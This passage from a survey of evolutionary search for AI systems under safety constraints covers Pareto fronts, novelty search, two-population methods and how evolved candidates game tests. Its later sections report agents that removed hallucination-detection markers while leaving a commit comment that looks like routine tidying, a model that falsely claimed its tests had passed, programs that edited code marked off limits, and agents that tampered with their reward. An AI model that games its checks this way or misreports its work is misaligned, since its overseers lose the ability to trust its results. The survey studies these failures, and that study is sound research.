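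Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), also reports results for EvoPref, but from a different experiment. That experiment used Llama-3-8B, ran the search for 200 rounds, and had two objectives, general reward and diversity of behaviour, with no separate score for harmlessness. EvoPref's average reward was 0.83, below the 0.88 of DPO, another gradient-based method. The two accounts may describe different versions of the system, but the figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

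### Prompts that resist misuse

In *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) evolved prompts instead of weights. The two objectives were accuracy on a simple language task and security, which a judge model measured by whether the prompted model helped with harmful requests. A language model rewrote each prompt in response to its mistakes, working on one objective until progress stopped and then on the other. Finally, it combined pairs of prompts. Each search used 50 task examples, 60 harmful requests and about 12,000 calls to language models.

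Sinha and colleagues thought full Pareto methods required too many resources. Their rule keeps a prompt if it is the best on one objective among prompts with nearly the same result on the other. This rule is looser than dominance because it can keep dominated prompts. In the population of six, a candidate with 65 points and a 3% violation rate would survive because no other candidate has a rate of 3%, even though C, D and E all dominate it. At the end, a weighted sum ranks the survivors.

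On a spelling task, the five best prompts under equal weights had these results:

| Rank | Accuracy | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.793 |

PhaseEvo, a method that optimises accuracy alone, reached an accuracy of 0.72 with a security of 0.407. On this task, most of the security could be gained with little loss of accuracy, but the last part seemed to require a larger loss. But the test had only 50 task examples, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 7 percentage points, and the apparent drop in accuracy from the fourth prompt to the first could be noise. On a sentiment task, accuracy and security did not visibly conflict. PromptBreeder, which also leaves security out of its objective, matched the new method's 0.93 accuracy and perfect security.

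The security score counted a stock refusal as secure, so unhelpful responses could earn full marks. A newer system, *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), corrects for this. It evolves harnesses, the code around a model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. In its safety tasks, half the reward came from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with matching harmless ones, so a harness that refused everything could earn at most half the reward. The search reached a safety score of 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a similar search that optimised accuracy alone. Accuracy on other tasks also rose, from 0.478 to 0.539.

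### Whether a front helps

The main argument for a front is that people often cannot say how much of one objective they would give up for another until they have seen the options. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* and would leave the choice to experts after the search. In the population of six, the experts would see that moving from E to D gains six points of task score for one extra percentage point of violations. Each further percentage point gains four points from D to C, 2.7 from C to B, and only 1.2 from B to A. A search with a fixed penalty weight gives the developer a single winner without showing these trade-offs.

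A front can also contain candidates that no weighted sum would pick. Suppose C scored 79 instead of 80. It would still be on the front, but if the weighted sum subtracted w points for each percentage point of violations, C would beat D only for w below 3 and beat B only for w above 3.3, so no value of w would select it.

This advantage may be small in practice. Mukherjee and Tanjim ranked their harnesses by a sum that weighted safety and accuracy equally, with a small deduction for computing cost. They still obtained the largest hypervolume of the 15 variants they compared, 0.481 against 0.362 for the accuracy-only search. The language model that proposed changes received the three results separately, which may have mattered more than the ranking rule. When it received scores without records of individual runs, safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754.

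*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in favour of dominance. To improve an agent's response to a single request, the system runs the agent seven times under different instructions. It keeps an archive of the runs that are undominated on task success, quality of the steps taken, and resistance to malicious text in the agent's tools. On a travel-planning benchmark, the system did better on task success and quality of steps than a version that ranked runs by fixed weights.

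Jiang and colleagues point out that an archive does not determine which candidate to use, so they add a separate selection rule. The rule discards every run that is worse than the original on task success or safety, then ranks the rest lexicographically. If no run qualifies, they keep the original. This final step applies the priorities and limits that Pareto selection left out of the search.

Whether to postpone them depends on what the developer already knows. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) treats finding the best prompt above a safety threshold and finding the whole front as two different problems. A developer with a firm limit of 2% has the first problem, so testing A and B only gives them information about candidates they will never use. Karl and colleagues likewise advise deciding case by case whether to treat a requirement as an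 objective or a constraint. A front is most useful when nobody knows yet what level of safety the task allows.

Choosing after the search, unlike choosing before it, can also tempt a developer to relax the limit, for example on seeing that C scores four points higher than D but exceeds the limit by half a percentage point. Writing down the limit before looking at the front, and recording any later change, would make such a change easier to notice.

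The scores on the front are also only estimates, and candidates that look safer than they are by luck tend to end up at its safe end. A candidate with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 13% chance of passing 200 independent test cases without a violation. In a population of 32 such candidates, about four would have a measured rate of 0%. The one with the best performance score among these goes on the front with an infinite crowding distance, and unless the developer tests it again, only another candidate with a measured rate of 0% can displace it.

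Karl and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the front on data the search has not used. Dushatskiy and colleagues did this, and multi-objective PBT kept its lead, though the lead shrank on some tasks. Testing on new data of the same kind reveals candidates that scored well by luck, but a network that gives every photograph the same answer will still get a perfect fairness score.

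## Searching for novelty within safety limits

NSGA-II favors unusual candidates only among those on the same front. Novelty search ignores the score and selects candidates purely for behaving differently from those already found.

### Why a search might ignore the score

A score can lead a search into a dead end. Suppose robots in a maze are scored by their straight-line distance from the exit. A corridor that stops at a wall just short of the exit earns a high score, so selection fills the population with robots that go there. The real route may start by leading away from the exit, and selection removes the robots that try it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception and argue that rewarding progress toward an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up somewhere new, so the dead end soon stops earning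 a reward and the population moves on. On some deceptive problems, novelty search quickly finds the best solution while searches guided by the score keep failing.

To use the method, the developer describes each candidate's behaviour by one or more numbers, such as the place where the robot stopped, and defines a distance d between behaviours. The novelty of candidate x is its mean distance from the k behaviours most like its own:

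ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are x's nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The most novel candidates of each round join the archive, so a behaviour becomes less novel the more often the search has produced it.

### Novelty and unsafe behaviour

Suppose candidates A to F are coding agents, and the developer describes each agent's behaviour by the number of files it typically changes per task. The numbers are again invented, and k is 2.

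| Candidate | Files changed | Novelty | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12.5 | 9% |
| B | 9 | 4 | 4% |
| C | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| D | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0.5% |
| F | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5% |

The three most novel candidates are A, B and C, which were also selected when the developer ranked by task score alone. In this population, the unsafe agents are the unusual ones. This is likely to be common, because developers usually start a search from behaviour they consider acceptable, so much of the unexplored behaviour is outside that range.

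Novelty search favours A only until the archive holds two other agents that change about 20 files, at which point A's novelty falls almost to zero. The search then rewards agents that change 40 files, or do something else that no candidate has done before. It therefore keeps rewarding new kinds of misbehaviour, whereas a search for high scores may keep selecting the same kind.

Quality diversity methods use the score again, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly. MAP-Elites, the best known, divides the range of behaviours into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. It picks parents from the occupied cells, makes altered copies of them, and assigns each child to the cell that matches its behaviour. The child fills the cell if it is empty, or replaces the occupant if the child scores higher.

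If the cells cover up to 3 files, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and 16 or more, MAP-Elites would keep E, C, B and A. It would drop D because C is in the same cell and scores four points higher. It would keep A, however unsafe it is, because no other candidate is in that cell. If the developer first rejects every candidate above the 2% limit, E and D fill the first two cells and the other two stay empty.

### A minimum standard for parents

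The simplest remedy is to let only acceptable candidates compete on novelty. Lehman and Stanley proposed this in their 2010 paper *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* and called it minimal criteria novelty search. They argued that natural evolution finds many ways of meeting the same minimum standard, to survive and reproduce, rather than pushing towards one goal. In their algorithm, a candidate that fails the standard gets a novelty score of zero, and the rest compete on how different they are.

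The method was tested on mazes with no outer walls, where ordinary novelty search did worse because robots could always find somewhere new by wandering outside.

A minimal criterion can be almost anything. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes the one on Earth as one of a vast range of possible criteria. In a simulated world called Chromaria, for instance, a creature reproduces if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine requires archived agents to still be able to edit code, which is also a minimal criterion, though for competence and not for safety.

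A minimal criterion can replace the measurement of novelty. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together, without an archive or any description of behaviour. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them. This approach is attractive for safety because the selection rule does not reward anything merely for being unusual.

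If no candidate meets the standard, the search becomes random, as it does with the death penalty. To prevent this, Lehman and Stanley suggested including a candidate known to meet it in the first population.

### Two populations

Another approach keeps the candidates that fail, but stops them from competing with those that pass. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, studied a method with two populations:

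1. Every new candidate goes into the feasible or the infeasible population, depending on whether it meets the limits.
2. The algorithm selects feasible parents by task score alone.
3. It selects infeasible parents by the size of their violation alone, so that their descendants move towards the limit.
4. Parents breed only within their own population, but a child joins whichever population it qualifies for.

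Of the six candidates, D, E and F would compete on score, and C, B and A on violation. The feasibility rules rank the candidates in the same order, but under those rules, when the population size is limited, C has to beat D or E to have offspring. Here C can have offspring without beating either, because it competes only with B and A.

Kimbrough and colleagues followed one run in detail, on a standard problem with seven variables and nine constraints. Each population had 50 members. The best feasible solution was within about 0.5% of the known optimum by generation 136 and matched it almost exactly after 5,000 generations. Throughout, infeasible parents produced about three feasible children per generation, while feasible parents produced five to seven infeasible ones.

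The second population, made up of infeasible candidates, recovered part of the solution after the feasible population lost it. Four of the variables are yes-or-no choices, and the right combination of the four first appeared among the feasible candidates in generation 20 but then disappeared from that population. It reappeared among the infeasible candidates in generation 26 and was present there in most later generations. If the search had discarded every violator, it would have had to find the combination again from feasible parents.

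This is one run on one problem, though Kimbrough and colleagues call it typical. They also concede that rejecting infeasible solutions outright may work better when the best solution lies well inside the limits and good ones lie near the edge, because the infeasible population keeps pulling the search towards the edge.

### Novelty search on game maps

In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) combined novelty search with separate populations for feasible and infeasible candidates. They point out that penalties work poorly with novelty search because a candidate's novelty depends on its neighbours. If a feasible candidate has an infeasible neighbour, it is unclear which of the two the penalty should affect. Separate populations avoid this problem because each candidate's novelty depends only on neighbours in its own population.

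The experiments evolved maps for strategy games. A map was playable if every base had an open path to all the other bases and resources, and the distance between two maps was the share of squares on which they differed. The largest maps were a hard test because only about 10 in a million random ones were playable. Each method had 50 runs of 100 generations, with a total population of 100 maps and k = 20. New maps came mainly from crossover, which combined parts of two parents.

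| Method, on large maps | Runs that found a playable map | Average playable maps at the end | Average difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search without limits | 34 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Minimal criteria novelty search | 7 | 85.9 | 18% |
| Two populations: novelty among playable maps, repair among the others | 50 | 48.9 | 36% |
| Two populations: novelty in both | 30 | 44.1 | 29% |

The strict criterion did worst at finding a playable map. With no playable maps at the start, it searched at random and failed in 43 of 50 runs. Novelty search without limits found playable maps more often but did not select for them, and usually lost them again within a generation or so. When the strict criterion did succeed, it filled the population with playable maps that resembled one another. The same happened on small maps, where playable ones were easy to find. Almost 97% of its final population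 was playable, but the maps were less varied than under any other method.

Two further experiments weaken the case for keeping infeasible candidates. When Liapis and colleagues made new maps only by mutating a single parent, every method found a playable large map in all 50 runs. The strict criterion took 20 generations on average, against 6 for the repair method, but it ended with 32 playable maps against 16, and they were just as varied. When the researchers kept crossover and put one playable map into the first population, the strict criterion no longer had to search at random. The diversity of its maps rose to 27%, though the version with novelty search in both populations reached 43%.

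In AI development, a strict safety limit may often reduce variety only a little. A language model that rewrites a program usually edits one parent, which is closer to mutation than to crossover, and the starting model has often already passed a safety test. The limit reduces variety much more if it is stricter than the starting model can meet.

The two-population methods also had to guarantee that feasible parents would produce at least half of all children. Without this guarantee, the version with novelty in both populations ended with barely one playable large map. A developer who keeps unsafe candidates should similarly reserve part of the search for safe ones.

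MAP-Elites also has a two-population version, Constrained MAP-Elites, which keeps feasible and infeasible candidates separately within each cell. The search can then try to repair a violator without first giving up its kind of behaviour. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *Talakat* to design levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges dense patterns of shots. An artificial player with adjustable strategy and dexterity tested the levels, so the search could look for levels that demanded a particular mix of the two. In the example of the six coding agents, A would stay in the cell for 16 or more files as an infeasible candidate, and the search would try to find a safe agent that works on that many files.

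### Unsafe candidates as ancestors

An unplayable parent does a playable map no harm, but an AI agent can inherit unsafe behaviour that the test misses.

Suppose A is fast because it changes many files at once, but it sometimes deletes files without asking. A confirmation step designed for bulk changes would lower its violation rate to 1% and its score to 88, still 12 points above D. The search needs two edits to reach this version from D. The first makes the agent change many files at once, and the second adds the confirmation step, which has no purpose without the first. Each edit appears in one child in 20.

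If the developer discards every unsafe candidate, a single child of D has to contain both edits, which happens once in 400 children. If unsafe agents like A may have offspring, the search takes about 20 children to find the new way of working and another 20 to add the confirmation step, which makes it ten times as fast.

But suppose also that one child of A in 50 has a different edit, which prevents deletions only in the kind of folder that the safety test uses. Of 100 children of A, about five have the real confirmation step, and another two pass the test but still delete files everywhere else. Those two never wait for confirmation, so they keep A's score of 90, and a rule that ranks passing candidates by task score will place them above the repaired agents. If A can't be a parent, such an agent needs both edits at once and appears once in 1,000 children of D.

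Lehman notes that an arbitrary mutation of a safe robot controller may be unsafe. He suggests looking for candidates that behave much the same after mutation, on the assumption that large changes in behaviour are more likely to be harmful.

A developer can let unsafe candidates have offspring without deploying them. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these two decisions separately. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check whether a request was authorised. Some edited programs saved time by storing an earlier permission and checking again only if the user's token had changed. These programs passed every test. After four generations, the experimenters added a rule that permission could lapse without the token changing, and the same programs began to allow forbidden actions.

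The experimenters then continued 72 search histories under four policies. The policies differed in whether the parent of the next edit, the program in use, both, or neither had to pass the updated tests. Where a policy did not require the updated tests, the old test results still counted.

| Parent must pass updated tests | Program in use must pass updated tests | Unsafe parents, of 432 | Unsafe programs in use, of 432 | Histories ending unsafe on independent tests, of 72 |
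|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47 | 132 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 132 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the safety benefit came from checking the program in use. With that check alone, the search edited unsafe parents 46 times, but the updated tests detected no unsafe program in use. The independent tests, which combined events in new ways, found two unsafe programs at the end, compared with none when parents also had to pass. This is consistent with programs inheriting flaws from their parents, but two cases in 72 could easily be chance.

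Ancestry mattered more for repairs. Starting from 42 failed programs, Zhang and colleagues asked language models to edit either the failed version or the original, correct program. Editing the original restored safety more often, though the size of the advantage varied by model. A developer who has a safe ancestor therefore has less reason to breed from a failed program.

The same study found that archives in general can keep unsafe programs when selection relies on old scores. This happened in 22 of 48 further histories that used parts of two existing evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, although each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program. When the experimenters updated the scores and continued the search, none of the 48 ended with a program that was unsafe on the main tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on the independent tests. MAP-Elites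 is vulnerable to this problem because a candidate can hold its cell for hundreds of rounds based on one early test.

### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a difficulty more basic than the choice of parents. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution has. A developer who wants a good classifier can select for accuracy, but in open-ended search the developer sets up conditions that might lead to something valuable and has only indirect influence over the results.

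Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the developer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but people pursue things that used to serve those ends, such as food and sex, and they use birth control. The gap between what evolution rewarded and what people pursue can be harmful, as with obesity, but Ecoffet and colleagues think it also made possible much of what people value, including art and justice. Completely closing the same gap in AI agents might therefore remove some of the creativity that makes open-ended search attractive.

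One paper compares two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it makes progress but may also publish the design of a weapon. The other controls what scientists study and whom they tell, and may discover very little. The paper doesn't say where between these extremes a search should operate, and its examples from nature are mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

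Its most useful proposal is a benchmark called selective discovery, in which the search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a forbidden one. For example, it might look for new robot policies without testing any that hits a wall. Minimal criteria and two-population methods would do badly at this because they reject a candidate only after testing it.

The main reply, from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, is to confine the search to a small neighbourhood around behaviours already known to be safe. This conflicts with the novelty formula, which rewards distance. The search can still travel far in small steps, because each new candidate that proves safe can become the centre of another neighbourhood. But it can't cross an unsafe gap, so it would never reach the improved version of A. Sheth and colleagues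 also propose a limit on how much each product may differ from the last, so that human reviewers can keep up.

They go further than Ecoffet and colleagues by claiming that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. The game map results are evidence against the strong form of this claim. On large maps with crossover, the two-population method with repair found playable maps sooner than novelty search without limits, kept far more of them, and produced more variety among them. A trade-off must appear once a method has no inefficiency left to remove, but few methods are likely to have reached that point.

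Their evidence for the triangle is OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public registry of skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. In this case a product grew faster than its security, which can happen without any search for novelty.

One argument for repeated safety testing starts from a definition under which a system is open-ended only if an observer who stops learning at some point will always meet later products that are harder to predict. A safety assessment made at that point therefore can't be relied on for everything the system produces afterward. The argument doesn't show that later products will be more harmful, because a harmless product such as a poem can be as hard to predict as a weapon.

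Sheth and colleagues also answer the objection that constraining open-ended systems destroys what makes them useful. They say they do not want broad limits on development, and would accept more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. Under this approach, the balance between novelty and safety depends on how much damage a failure could do.

*Habitats* (2026), a system whose code Google DeepMind published, takes a similar approach. It automatically generates objectives for agents as runnable code. Its responsible-use statement warns that outside controlled simulations, this could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in the evaluation. The experiments ran only in isolated simulations, and the statement says real use would need restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes. Most of these safeguards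 limit what a candidate can do without limiting which candidates the search can produce.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Novelty search tends to find unsafe behaviour, which makes it useful for testing finished systems. Lehman describes a 2010 project that used it to uncover hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. He also describes a 2015 project in which a single run of a quality diversity algorithm found a varied set of images that a vision network confidently misidentified. *OpenART* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It keeps the task and the safety rules fixed and evolves the environment the agent sees, to find conditions in which the agent breaks the rules. Its collection has more than 10,000 scenarios in 50 domains. Evolving the environment gave a larger advantage in more complex scenarios. Some unsafe effects became visible only late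 in a long interaction, so a short test would have missed them.

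## How evolving populations have gamed tests

OpenART searches for failures by design, but selection also finds flaws in a test when developers don't intend it to, because a candidate that passes by exploiting a flaw is copied just like one that passes as intended. In the recorded cases, candidates exploited conditions that revealed a test was under way, randomness, the measuring instrument, or the wording of a limit.

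A gamed check can be worse than no check, even if it leaves the candidates' behaviour unchanged, because the developer trusts a false result. It can also reject candidates that don't game it and keep those whose faults it doesn't detect.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

The best-known case involves digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and compete to reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes it in a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms could also replicate faster by performing certain tasks, which would have obscured the effect, so Ofria tried to stop replication rates from rising. After each mutation, the system paused and tested how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate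 environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others in the population.

Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore recorded no replication, but in the main environment these organisms replicated faster than their ancestors. A mutation that made replication depend on the inputs could spread without any organism understanding that it was in a test, because it protected its carriers from deletion.

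Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs them with probability p. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards gets a share p of the possible speed advantage. The product p(1 − p) is greatest when p is one half, which is also the example Lehman and colleagues give. The system tested only new mutants, so an organism that passed once by chance could leave any number of unmutated copies that were never tested.

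The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and, while the population was running, deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured replication in the environment where the organisms lived, so there was no separate test for them to recognise. A developer can rarely do the same for safety, because measuring harm in real use means letting some of it happen.

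Replication rates would have risen even without Ofria's first check, and probably sooner, so the check didn't make the organisms' behaviour worse. But it deleted only the fast-replicating mutants it could detect, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought the rates were under control. Ofria noticed the problem because rates in the main population were still rising.

Randomising a test is sometimes enough to prevent gaming. In another of the anecdotes, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the two always alternated. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating each time. Shuffling the order solved the problem. Random guessing gained a network nothing in this test, whereas in Ofria's a single lucky pass could establish a whole lineage.

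### Tampering with the measuring instrument

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other candidates got perfect scores too, so selection could no longer separate good repairs from bad ones.

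In a more recent case, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, to reduce a kind of hallucination. The agents ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, without calling the tool. In one log it wrote that six software tests had passed, though it had run none.

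Each time an agent really used a tool, its software wrote special markers into the log. A model that made up a tool result tended to imitate the log, markers included, so the detector looked for markers in the model's own text. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding made-up results. An agent with none could earn up to 1 more if every call to the model had used a tool. The final score was the average over three software-repair tasks, so the maximum was 2. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and instructed them not to change the markers.

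The search ran for 150 iterations, and one agent reached 1.67 without gaming the score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented result from the model's output when the software found that no tool had run. This can keep the agent from relying on invented results, though the model can still produce them.

Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log and recorded tool use in a different format, so the detector found nothing even though the agent had not solved the problem. The new code includes a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a reviewer could easily mistake for routine tidying. Ranking by score puts this agent first, and any pass mark low enough to admit the honest agent would also admit this one.

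In the lineage that gamed the check, using it was worse than having no check, because the edit also removed the evidence that had made hallucinations easy to spot. The same check also led the search to an agent with a real improvement, which a search for coding ability alone would have been less likely to find. The experiment was useful because Zhang and colleagues read the winning agent's code instead of relying on its score.

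The search disabled a detector within two edits, even though it had no access to the detector's code. A single run can't show how often this would happen. Zhang and colleagues add that gaming was more frequent when the checking code was visible, but they give no rates. They also used only three tasks, which they considered sufficient because an agent that hallucinates on one task is likely to do so on others. If the tasks were independent, however, an agent that invented results on one task in five would get through all three about half the time.

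Other program searches have changed what a measurement means without touching the evaluator's files. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One found that the system had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its "length". During set-up, a separate AI agent looked for loopholes that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. It caught many common ones, but new ones often emerged during the search. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model. Some programs altered the loss function, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce. The evaluator now overrides any such change with its own loss function when the program runs.

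### Agents that can change their own reward

A diverse population might offer some protection against tampering, because it could keep a candidate that doesn't tamper, which a search for the highest score would discard. Researchers tested this in 2023 in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent earned reward by pushing a diamond into a goal area and lost reward for each rock there, but it could step on squares that reversed the value of diamonds or rocks. In the other, an agent had to keep tomato plants watered, but it could step on a square that made every plant look watered. The researchers also kept a hidden score that counted only reward earned as intended.

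Four evolutionary algorithms each ran ten times. NEAT, which selects for reward, never kept an agent with a high hidden score in either world. MAP-Elites and a related quality diversity method kept agents that did the task as intended in every run, as long as behaviour was described by features relevant to the task, such as where the diamond and rocks ended up. Even then, the number of tampering agents in the tomato world grew throughout the search.

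In the tomato world, diversity gave much less protection when the description recorded only which actions an agent took. Under the method related to MAP-Elites, all the agents ended up tampering, because many different routes lead to the same square. So a varied population helps only if it varies in the right respect, and the developer still has to pick out the honest agents. The experimenters soon found a good honest agent by going through the agents from highest reward to lowest and discarding the cheats. But they identified the cheats by the hidden score, which a developer with a flawed test doesn't have.

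None of these experiments used a safety check in selection, so they can't show whether adding one makes tampering worse. But when tampering earned a higher score, selection favored candidates that tampered over those that didn't.

### Obeying the wording of a limit

GenProg also produced programs that met a limit or passed a test without doing what they were meant to do. One project capped the processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation, and the search produced programs that slept forever. Because a sleeping program does no computation, these programs stayed within the cap and saved processor time, but they never finished their work. In another project, the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

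Language models store data about each part of a prompt in a memory called the KV cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which entries to keep when this memory is limited. In two of four early runs, the winning program scored 95.6, the same as a model with unlimited memory, because it kept every entry. An edit had dropped the few characters of code that cut the list to the permitted length, and the evaluator never counted the entries. After the researchers added a count and corrected the two programs, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark with 88% of the entries discarded.

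The same trick appeared in a longer run. By step 1,073 an honest program had reached 90.7, close to the best result that Poudel and colleagues obtained by any method. By step 1,264 a program that kept everything had taken the lead with 95.6, and the search discarded the honest one. This time the edit was in a section of code that a comment marked as off limits. The search software didn't enforce the comment or mention it in its standard prompt to the language model. The comment probably didn't make the programs any worse, but it led the researchers to assume wrongly that the software protected that section.

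*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program meant to balance work among a model's "experts" (specialised sub-networks). It achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of them no weight. Gaming was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

An audit by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, suggests how common such programs are. It covered 600 searches, 120 on each of five tasks. The auditors checked whether each search's best program had actually done the task, rerunning it where necessary.

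| Task | What the scorer would accept | Searches whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with only 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that understated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
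| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The plans that understated their price passed a check on whether the data arrived. The scorer calculated the price from figures the program itself supplied, so those programs exploited the way price was measured, not the wording of a limit.

Exploits can decide the result even if few searches produce them, because developers run many searches and keep the best program. If 2.5% of searches end in an exploit that beats every legitimate program, the best program from 40 independent searches will be an exploit about 64% of the time. A transaction scheduler found by one method appeared to be five times as good as the best program from independent sampling, but its advantage fell to 2% after auditors removed the exploit.

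Exploits also spread within a search. In the worst case, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the candidates had the score it produced. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper that tries to prevent this. A second AI agent reads each program that passes the evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. But this inspection is part of selection, so it favours any exploit that the second agent mistakes for a legitimate solution.

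How often programs game the test depends on the language model as well as the scorer. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with a different model, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

### Repairs that left another gap

Ofria's second test was better than the first, but organisms got past it too. Other researchers have also had their revised tests gamed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and at first measured the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then measured how far each creature's initially lowest block rose above the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy "head" on a long pole. They toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, scoring almost ten times as high without jumping.

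In another case, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it to rule this out. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded two such repairs in more detail in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*. They trained a language model to pack circles into a square and let it repair its own validator when an accurate outside check disagreed. They deliberately started with an incomplete validator, which did not test whether circles overlapped or crossed the boundary. The model scored 35.5 on this validator with packings that the outside check scored at zero. The first repair added both tests but tolerated overlaps of 10⁻⁸, where the task allowed only 10⁻¹², and a later solution exploited the difference. After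 a second repair, the two checks agreed, and the score reached 2.636, the same as AlphaEvolve's.

That model learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, not by selection from a population. The sequence is still informative because the second gap was much smaller than the first, which shows that a check can remove most opportunities to cheat even if candidates eventually beat it.

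*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports how often a repair leaves another gap. An AI adversary looked for bad answers that would score well on a grading rubric, and the system added criteria to penalise them. When the adversary attacked the repaired rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), and the system then patched those too. Most often, the exploit contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. The repairs raised the share of tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1% to 33%. The adversary was looking for exploits on purpose, so an ordinary evolutionary search would probably find them more slowly.

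Repairs can also make the remaining exploits harder to notice. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for high-scoring strategies under 72 simulated sets of regulations on subjects such as finance and immigration. Whenever it found a loophole, they added a rule to close it. The patches often closed only the shallow version of the loophole, and with further training the model found subtler ones. This was again reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search over a population of prompts. On 32 sets of rules based on real regulations, the evolutionary search rediscovered 53% of the loopholes that lawmakers had later closed, without any instruction to look for them, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning.

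### When a check helps and when it does harm

Most of these cases don't show whether the check was worse than none, because they don't compare what the winners actually do when the same search is run with and without the check. Collections of anecdotes also favour surprising failures, since a check that works is less interesting to report.

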